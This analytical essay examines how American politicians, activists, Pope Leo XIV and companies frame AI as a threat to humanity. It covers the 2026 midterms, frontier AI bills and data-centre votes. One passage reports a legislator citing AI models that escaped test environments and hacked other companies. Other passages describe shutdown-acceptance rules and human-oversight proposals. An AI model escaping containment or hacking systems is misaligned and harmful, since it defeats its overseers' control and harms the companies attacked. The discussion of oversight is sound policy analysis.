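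He said AI tutors would teach children the secular and "globalist" values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He also said permanent unemployment would make every family dependent on welfare, husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and artificial partners would put young people off marriage. He thought the people building superintelligence already treat it as a god, and he called it a "sand-god" because silicon chips come from sand.

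Miller wants a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced by treaties, but he doesn't oppose all AI. He advises a company that uses AI to match people who want to marry and have children.

Miller's talk combines the extinction, replacement and dignity appeals, but much of it defends only some humans. He told conservatives who want borders against "alien people" that they should also want digital borders against "alien intelligences". Under the common ingroup identity model, the contrast with machines makes human outsiders seem closer. Miller instead asks listeners to extend their hostility from immigrants to machines. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that people who worry about automation tend to think worse of immigrants, so the analogy might strengthen both attitudes, though nobody appears to have tested this.

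Miller also urged his audience to treat developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". A secular progressive might accept that developers are betraying the species but would see little relevance in the charge of apostasy.

Bannon mainly attacks transhumanism and the rich men he accuses of pursuing it. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He wrote the foreword to *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, a 2023 book by his show's correspondent Joe Allen. Bannon objects to changing what humans are, and also to the power that technology magnates would have over people who stay unenhanced, whom he calls digital serfs. Sanders's supporters could easily share the second objection, but some might reject the first, such as those who hope that brain implants will treat paralysis.

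### Workers, ownership and the left's missing story

For Sanders, the central question is who owns the machines. In October 2025, his staff on a Senate committee published a report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weak evidence because the staff asked ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk. The report's remedies, which don't depend on the estimate, include a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers, and a share of ownership for employees.

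On this view, a robot that takes a warehouse worker's job could instead give her a longer weekend if she owned part of it. Miller would still object if her income came from the state. He expects AI companies to offer generous welfare payments in return for taking everyone's work, and he thinks people would lose their dignity even if the companies paid. Both men defend workers, but Sanders wants to share the gains from automation, while Miller wants to prevent full automation.

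Besides discussing economics, Sanders has released videos in which he warns of AI's "existential risk" while talking to the chatbot Claude. The geographer Stephanie Wakefield describes them in a hostile essay, *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026).

Catherine Bracy thinks too few progressives talk this way. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she complains that the left's work on AI "lacks soul". She argues that many progressives dismiss AI as hype and so have little to say about a world in which it is powerful. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether the machines are truly intelligent, because they are already changing people's lives.

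Progressives who take AI seriously tend to talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", and Bracy thinks these phrases don't move most people. People react most strongly when AI affects their children, their relationships or their sense of who they are, and conservatives speak to those feelings. She had heard the best argument for regulating AI from Bannon, in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. She wants to keep the left's demands about corporate power but attach them to a story about what it means to be human.

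Bracy attended the New Orleans meeting that produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. She had never met 97% of the people there, and a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved her to tears. She left wondering how questions about the soul related to TechEquity's work. Even so, she thinks the declaration lacks the coherent story a political statement needs.

Message tests support part of her argument. In Engagious's dial tests, the line "AI is dehumanizing" did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives, so the left's voters seem open to such language. But in Diffusion's British test, a message about giving workers and unions a say scored slightly higher than one about human control. The left's economic themes may be popular enough, and its vocabulary may be the bigger problem. Bracy also blames a lack of money, which a better story would not fix.

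### Pope Leo XIV on tools and persons

In his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that AI systems differ in kind from people. He writes that they have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what love, work or friendship means. He also calls for robust regulation and asks developers to put the common good before profit, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

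He returned to the subject on 30 October, telling scientists at a Vatican meeting that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise, "Machines are tools, not persons", in the translation quoted by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. His practical objection to legal personhood for AI was that it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". Suppose a hospital's software denies a patient treatment. If the software were a legal person, the hospital and the developer could tell the patient to sue it instead of them.

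This argument would hold even if a machine could suffer, so people who are unsure about machine consciousness can accept it. The encyclical's claim that machines feel nothing is harder to accept for the many Americans who told the Sentience Institute that sentient AIs would deserve respect.

Pope Leo includes migrants in the humanity he defends. In the same speech, he warned that people on a "target list" or in a border-control database may become data points. Miller wants conservatives to add digital borders to physical ones, whereas Leo worries about how digital systems affect people at the physical border. Trump's supporters could agree with Leo about legal personhood and still reject this warning.

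He also gives international bodies a larger role than a nationalist would like. The official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), calls for shared standards, independent supervision and effective international institutions. It urges governments to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Miller wants treaties too, but in the same talk he condemned the AI industry as "aggressively globalist".

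In the speech, Leo said that AI's future depends on human choices and that people have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes refuse particular uses, but he did not call for an end to AI development. He also wants AI's benefits to reach the people who need them most, which is closer to Sanders's view than to Miller's. The papal quotation that voters liked in Toscano and Stone's survey is much less demanding than these proposals.

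### Human control in company and government statements

Companies have adopted similar language. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had drafted a "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" for its own models, which puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

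These rules, like the declaration's off-switch clause, do little for people who fear the AI's owner. The Next Web reported in October that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. In most workplaces, the employer would decide who has that authority. Sanders would still object to a model that replaced a call centre's staff, even if it obeyed every instruction and so remained under human control.

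Governments also use the phrase. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that China's account of the talks said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

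Even a written promise would leave open how much the human has to do. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer's list is involved in each decision, but hardly has time to check any target. The Pope goes further and asks for human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". The Shenzhen statements show that rival governments can use species-level language together, but not that either has given up any military advantage for it.

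### When the nation replaces the species

Much American news coverage attributes the danger from AI to other people. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) studied how Fox News had discussed AI risk since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The network mostly attributed the danger to China or to the left's attempts to impose its ideology, and it treated individuals as responsible for protecting themselves. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

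Each of these accounts suggests a different remedy. If China is the danger, the United States should build AI faster. If the left is the danger, companies should stop training "woke" chatbots. If careless users are the danger, people should learn to spot scams and the government can stay out of it. None of these remedies requires conservatives to work with progressives, and the second blames progressives for the problem.

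*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found right-leaning outlets describing AI as a leftist agenda and a threat to free speech. Hansen's reading still relies heavily on judgement, and Hansen openly writes from a political position, favouring AI that serves "human flourishing". The left-leaning press can be just as alarmed. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) found "profoundly paranoid" writing about AI in both Fox News and The New York Times. The two studies are compatible because outlets can share a tone but blame different people.

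Fox's coverage isn't uniform either. Fox News published a column about an apocalyptic AI warning that included the words "Be afraid. Be very afraid." The same page carried a complaint by the network's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, that talk about AI contains too much "doomerism". Coverage also doesn't determine what viewers think, since Trump voters tell pollsters they want AI regulated. To measure the coverage's influence, researchers could randomly assign Republicans to watch a segment about either Chinese AI or losing control of AI, then ask whether they would support an agreement with China.

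Political scientists call it securitization when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. The speaker has to name something that needs protecting, which can be a country or humanity. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations and the media. Most of the scientific organisations wanted to protect humanity, while the national-security bodies wanted to protect the United States.

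A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence refers to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in each text by theme. Military themes made up 10.7% of the labels in the commission's report and 1.6% in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. For regulation, the figures were 3.3% and 20.3%. The researchers chose the texts by hand, so the percentages describe these documents and not American debate in general. They do show that different parts of one government can use either military or regulatory language.

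Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give two reasons why appeals to the nation tend to be stronger than appeals to humanity. A nation has a clear rival, which strengthens its members' sense of belonging, much as Brewer's theory of distinctiveness would predict. It also has a government that can act, so a voter who fears China can ask a senator for a larger defence budget, whereas no authority can act on behalf of humanity.

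Sometimes the two frames lead to the same policy. A government that fears an attack on its own people may require AI companies to prevent their models from helping to make bioweapons, which also protects other countries. The United States gave up its biological weapons for national reasons before countries negotiated a treaty against them. Better security at AI companies might begin as a defence against Chinese spies and also keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

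The frames conflict when the nation's goal is to develop advanced AI before its rivals. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI with general human abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that a country close to losing such a race might attack its rival's data centres.

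Miller answers that the United States and China are racing towards a cliff, and that once both governments see it, neither would gain by secretly breaking a ban. But this works only if both think the danger is large enough. Suppose a government expects a gain *G* if superintelligence stays under control and a loss *L* if it doesn't, and puts the chance of losing control at *p*. Leaving its rival aside, it does better to stop when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should stop when *p* is above 10%. A government that put the chance at 5% would continue, even if its rival put it at 50%. Fear that the rival will build superintelligence anyway makes a government even less willing to stop.

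### Who can speak for humanity?

Some critics object to species-level language whichever side uses it. In *Frontier Panic*, Wakefield compares alarm about AI with the climate politics of the 2010s. She argues that climate scientists defined thresholds that humanity must not cross, and that experts gained authority by keeping everyone else away from those thresholds. She thinks AI safety follows the same pattern. The term "frontier model" used to mean one of the most advanced systems, but since about 2023 it has also meant a dangerous one that needs special oversight.

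Wakefield accepts that some risks are real, such as an AI-assisted hack of the Pentagon, but she objects when Sanders, the Pope and safety campaigners speak "in humanity's name" about how people and machines should develop. She thinks the real contest is over whose purposes AI will serve, and she fears that governments and a few companies will close off a period of experimentation and justify this as safety.

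*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a related case from the left. It argues that talk of catastrophe hides present conflicts over water, electricity, labour and stolen creative work, and that such talk gives industry insiders more authority than democratic debate does. It also argues that such talk can justify licences that large companies can afford but small competitors can't.

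Nobody has elected Miller, Sanders or the Pope to represent humanity. This objection has more force against those who would write the rules than against those who warn of a danger, because only making rules requires a mandate. It also applies to developers, because a company that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be deciding for everyone without asking them. Wakefield herself appeals to "the American way" of experimenting, though many Americans want AI to slow down.

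The critics' concern that alarm leads to excessive rules is more justified for some rules than for others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly share it, and cite a warning that states may use security claims to expand their power. But they point out that companies in aviation and medicine already have to report test results, without anyone declaring an emergency. Government monitoring of every AI system above a certain capability would go well beyond these requirements. Miller's worldwide shutdown would probably need even more intrusive enforcement, with inspectors in data centres around the world, so the critics' case is much stronger against his proposal than against safety tests.

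The left-wing critics concede that the effect of licensing depends on its design. Legislators could exempt small developers, although large companies would have more lobbyists trying to shape the exemptions. The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms has less support, at least as it applies to the public, given Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues for calmer language about AI to reduce the risk of violence. Campaigners who believe extinction is likely can't reasonably be expected to keep quiet about it, but they can describe the danger without following Miller in calling engineers traitors to the species.

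### Shared demands and points of conflict

Some of the conflicts below are already public. Others would probably emerge once the partners had to agree on a law.

| Shared demand | Who makes it | Point of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain the most powerful AI | Miller, Bannon, Sanders | Miller wants a worldwide shutdown, Bannon an executive order and Sanders an act of Congress. |
| Curb the power of AI companies | Bannon, Sanders, Bracy | Sanders wants workers to own a share, which many conservatives would see as socialism. |
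| Protect the dignity of work | Miller, Sanders | Miller wants husbands to remain breadwinners. Sanders wants shorter hours and shared profits. |
| Protect children and relationships | Miller, Bracy | Miller defends religion and traditional marriage. Bracy wants protection for families alongside limits on corporate power. |
| Deny AI legal personhood | Leo XIV, the declaration's signatories | Leo XIV rules out machine experience. Some partners might reconsider if a machine seemed able to suffer. |
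| Agree on rules between countries | Miller, Leo XIV | Miller wants a ban on superintelligence but attacks globalism. Leo XIV wants strong international institutions. |
| Keep humans in charge of military force | Leo XIV, the US and Chinese governments | Leo XIV wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The governments have announced no such ban. |

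## Elections and legislation as tests of the coalition

People can agree to defend humanity without supporting any particular law, but legislators have to take a position when a bill comes to a vote. In the best-known cross-party vote on AI, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the think tank FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Since then, AI has featured in a midterm election, several federal bills and dozens of local votes on data centres. Left and right have often taken the same side, though usually for reasons that have little to do with a conflict between humans and machines.

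### The vote against a moratorium

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, led the effort to remove the moratorium. Blackburn had first negotiated a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, but then decided that it would still leave children, musicians and conservatives exposed to large technology companies. Tennessee had recently passed a law to stop AI from copying singers' voices. Seventeen Republican governors defended the right of states to protect their residents, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected too.

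Appeals to humanity as a whole played little part in the debate over the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House, came closest when she warned that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. That is a worry about control, but she also called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary consumer product could have made most of the other arguments.

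The 99 votes to remove the moratorium also overstate the opposition to it. Cruz voted to remove it once it was clear that he would lose, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. The House had passed the budget bill with a moratorium weeks earlier.

Senators could vote the same way without agreeing on any rule for AI, since a progressive could be protecting a California law on catastrophic risks and a conservative a Tennessee law on singers' voices. Federalism therefore explains the vote better than a shared fear of AI does, although some senators may have had both in mind.

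### What voters said before the midterms

At the end of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, the public-affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence. Of these, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The firm had earlier surveyed 2,000 adults on the subject for the Future of Life Institute (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

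Mousicos suggests that fears about AI could steer the midterms, but these figures measure opinions about AI, not votes. An overall majority also doesn't show that the parties agree. In an electorate split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, 58% opposition could come from 58% of each party, or from 75% of one and 41% of the other.

A second poll did find agreement between the parties. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had just lost a race for Congress, commissioned it for a new organisation. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Half of the 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The agreement was about which people should be in charge, so it supports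 a corporate-power frame more than a species-level one.

Polls in September differed on which party voters trusted on AI. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, and Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called AI the poll's only silver lining for the party. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found independents siding with the Democrats on AI, the economy and international conflicts. Democrats went on to win control of Congress. If the first poll was right, they won despite being trusted slightly less on AI, and if the second was right, AI was only one of several issues in their favour.

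An issue that few people rank highly can still decide a close race. The Argument found that 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Suppose these voters would normally split evenly between two candidates, but AI leads them to split 70 to 30. That shifts the overall margin by 2.4 percentage points (6% × 0.4) toward the candidate they prefer. This can happen only if the candidates differ clearly on AI and voters know it.

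### Rival committees and the Bores primary

Most of the AI money in the midterms came from two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

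The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The two groups together spent about $23 million, nearly 30% of the total the tracker recorded for all 68 seats. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

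Bores's defeat is poor evidence that voters reject AI safety, because Lasher also campaigned on it, as Stan notes. The race also doesn't test a coalition between the parties, since only registered Democrats can vote in New York's Democratic primaries. It does show that higher spending doesn't guarantee a win, because Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one.

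Democrats had other reasons to hesitate over Bores. He had worked for the data company Palantir, though he said he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the race as a proxy battle between two parts of the technology industry. A voter who disliked both might have preferred someone else.

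*How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes a battle over how technology will change work, life and society, but the two sides argued about something narrower. In an article listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), Bores complained about a super PAC "bankrolled by tech billionaires". Leading the Future said that it supported regulation but that Congress should take the lead. Neither argument sets humanity against machines. Bores also warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. It evidently did not deter everyone in Congress, where members had proposed three strong bills by December, but state legislators with less money may be more cautious.

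### The general election

Among November's competitive races, the industry spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Andrews's nickname for Graham is the clearest sign that AI mattered in this race, but it refers to buildings, electricity and water more than to human survival. The national mood is a simpler explanation for the result. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, Democrats led Republicans 51% to 39% in the vote for the House. A 12-point lead could elect a Democrat in places where the party usually loses, whatever the candidates thought about AI.

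Stan also reports that most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to Fortune's tally of the closest races. If voters had mainly punished candidates for opposing AI safeguards, the Republicans supported by Public First should have done better than the others. A general swing against Republicans would have produced much the same pattern, though Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". The comparison is rough because the two networks may have chosen candidates with different chances of winning.

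Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, nearly half of it in South Carolina and most of the rest on safe seats. Victories in safe seats are weak evidence of its influence, since those candidates would probably have won anyway. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

None of these results shows why people voted as they did. A Republican who voted for Andrews might have been thinking of a data centre, the price of food or the war with Iran. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an election, and asking those who switched parties whether they knew the candidates' positions on AI. They could also compare similar districts where some candidates campaigned on AI and others didn't.

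### Bills before the September warnings

Legislators from both parties were working together on AI well before Amodei and other company leaders called for a slowdown. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Three days after Amodei's essay, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The alarm may have given them an opportunity to push for that vote.

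House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Committee approval is a weak sign of agreement because party leaders still decide whether a bill gets a full vote.

On 16 September, a group of organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with three minimum demands: that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine advanced models, and that states keep the right to go further. The signatories include Public Citizen and Common Cause from the left and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In the joint letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they used species-level language, warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

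But most of the letter is about companies that set their own rules, break the public's trust and conceal incidents. It also cites national security and children's safety. A senator could have agreed to all three demands without accepting the warning about humanity.

### Who sponsors the frontier bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

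| Proposal | Main difference | Leading Democrats | Leading Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Audits and incident reports, with uniform national standards | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan | None |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Adam Schiff | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Celeste Maloy |

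Excluding the July version, the leading sponsors are four Democrats and one Republican. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, and its sponsors had not yet formally introduced it. This is much less agreement between the parties than the polls suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

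The history of the FRONTIER Act suggests that the parties disagree more about state laws than about the dangers of AI. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, they introduced a bill with narrower preemption. Obernolte sponsored it with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

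Obernolte said the July bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement released by Obernolte's office that he preferred uniform standards to a patchwork of fifty state laws. Preemption therefore had supporters in both parties. Companies that operate nationwide have an interest in following one set of rules, so lobbying could explain some of this agreement.

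None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, a Republican who had not joined the revised bill. He may have objected to losing preemption, to the government's power to block models, or to the timing. But for Maloy, also a Republican, leaving power to the states was a reason to take part. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes her as saying that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards.

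The SAFE AI Act comes closest to turning the appeal to human control into law. It would let a federal agency limit how fast an AI system's capabilities grow and require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

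But its sponsors hardly used species-level language when they presented it, and none of them mentioned extinction or the replacement of humans. Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself, and mentioned models that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy said companies should show that "they've done their homework" before releasing a powerful system. Beyer spoke of a safer future "for the country and the world" and of warnings from experts.

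Schiff did use such language. In September, he wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind" for years, and he described recent events as science fiction come to life (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 2026). His MONITOR Act has no Republican partner. Three proposals are too few to show that the language put Republicans off. They may have reacted more to Schiff himself, who is a strong partisan cue because he led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial.

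Republicans may also see less need for a law while their president is acting. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice of approving models before release. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A Republican could support both pre-release approval and outside audits and still refuse to sponsor a Democrat's bill.

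### Companies that ask for rules

Lobbying makes cross-party support hard to interpret. Both AI networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so each can give members of either party a reason to adopt its position. The companies' public statements also don't show which laws they want. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

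In early December, Brockman and Altman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman is also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. He may see no contradiction, since one can believe that national standards are the best way to keep humans in control. But a politician who repeats the phrase could be supporting either strict licensing or a single permissive rulebook.

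Members of the two parties also unite easily against a human opponent. At hearings in the first week of December, both Democrats and Republicans attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of the company's chips to China. Huang said he had not known about the diversion. The two parties agreed within a national-security frame, which might help pass stricter export controls but would make it harder to win support for a treaty with China.

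Bills that Congress does not pass before the new members arrive in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so supporters of a frontier AI law will almost certainly need Republicans. Both parties are already preparing for 2028. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, wants his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast, while Trahan wants Democrats to deliver protections before the presidential election. If each party campaigns on its own approach, voters may disagree more about AI as they hear more about it.

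### Left and right against data centres

Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night of the midterms. No federal AI bill has won comparable support from voters. Many of these majorities probably included voters from both parties, since most Republicans and Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they opposed a data centre in their area.

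The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents of data centres have already organised. But organised opposition doesn't guarantee a majority, and opponents lost only one of the 41 votes, which suggests they had support well beyond the people who started the campaigns.

Political opponents can also cooperate more easily on a ballot measure than in an election between candidates. A measure has no party label, so a Republican can vote against a data centre without helping a Democrat. In South Carolina, a Republican with the same complaint had to abandon their party's candidate to act on it. For this reason alone, cue theory would predict more agreement on the measures than in the Senate race.

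People can vote against a data centre without sharing a view of humanity. One neighbour may worry about electricity bills, another about water and a third about automation, which is something like a species-level concern. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that voters with this third concern exist, because support for a local ban fell when the alternative included AI safeguards and job protections. But the ballots did not record voters' reasons for accepting or rejecting the data centre.

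Campaigners could test the effect of the frame in a future vote by randomly assigning neighbourhoods to receive a leaflet about electricity and water, a leaflet about keeping humans in control of AI, or no leaflet. Vote counts by neighbourhood would show which message raised opposition, and surveys could show whether it did so among both Democrats and Republicans.

A local victory also has limited effects on AI, because a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, where the residents may be poorer or less organised. People who want to prevent superintelligence would gain only a delay, but those who wanted to protect the local water supply would have won completely, so the two groups may stop working together as soon as the developer leaves.

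Data centres divided both parties in Washington. On 20 November, the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for energy projects and includes provisions on data centres and electricity customers. Among possible presidential candidates, Hawley and the Democrats Cory Booker, Mark Kelly, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock voted no. Cruz and the Democrats Ruben Gallego, Elissa Slotkin and Amy Klobuchar voted yes, according to news reports collected in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*.

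Members of both parties crossed party lines in these votes, but the votes are hard to read as votes on AI because the bill also covered wind and solar farms, fossil fuels and environmental reviews. Democrats disagreed with each other about their priorities on green energy as well as data centres. Indigenous groups opposed the bill because they said it would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes. One critic called it an "existential threat", referring to "Indian country" rather than humanity.
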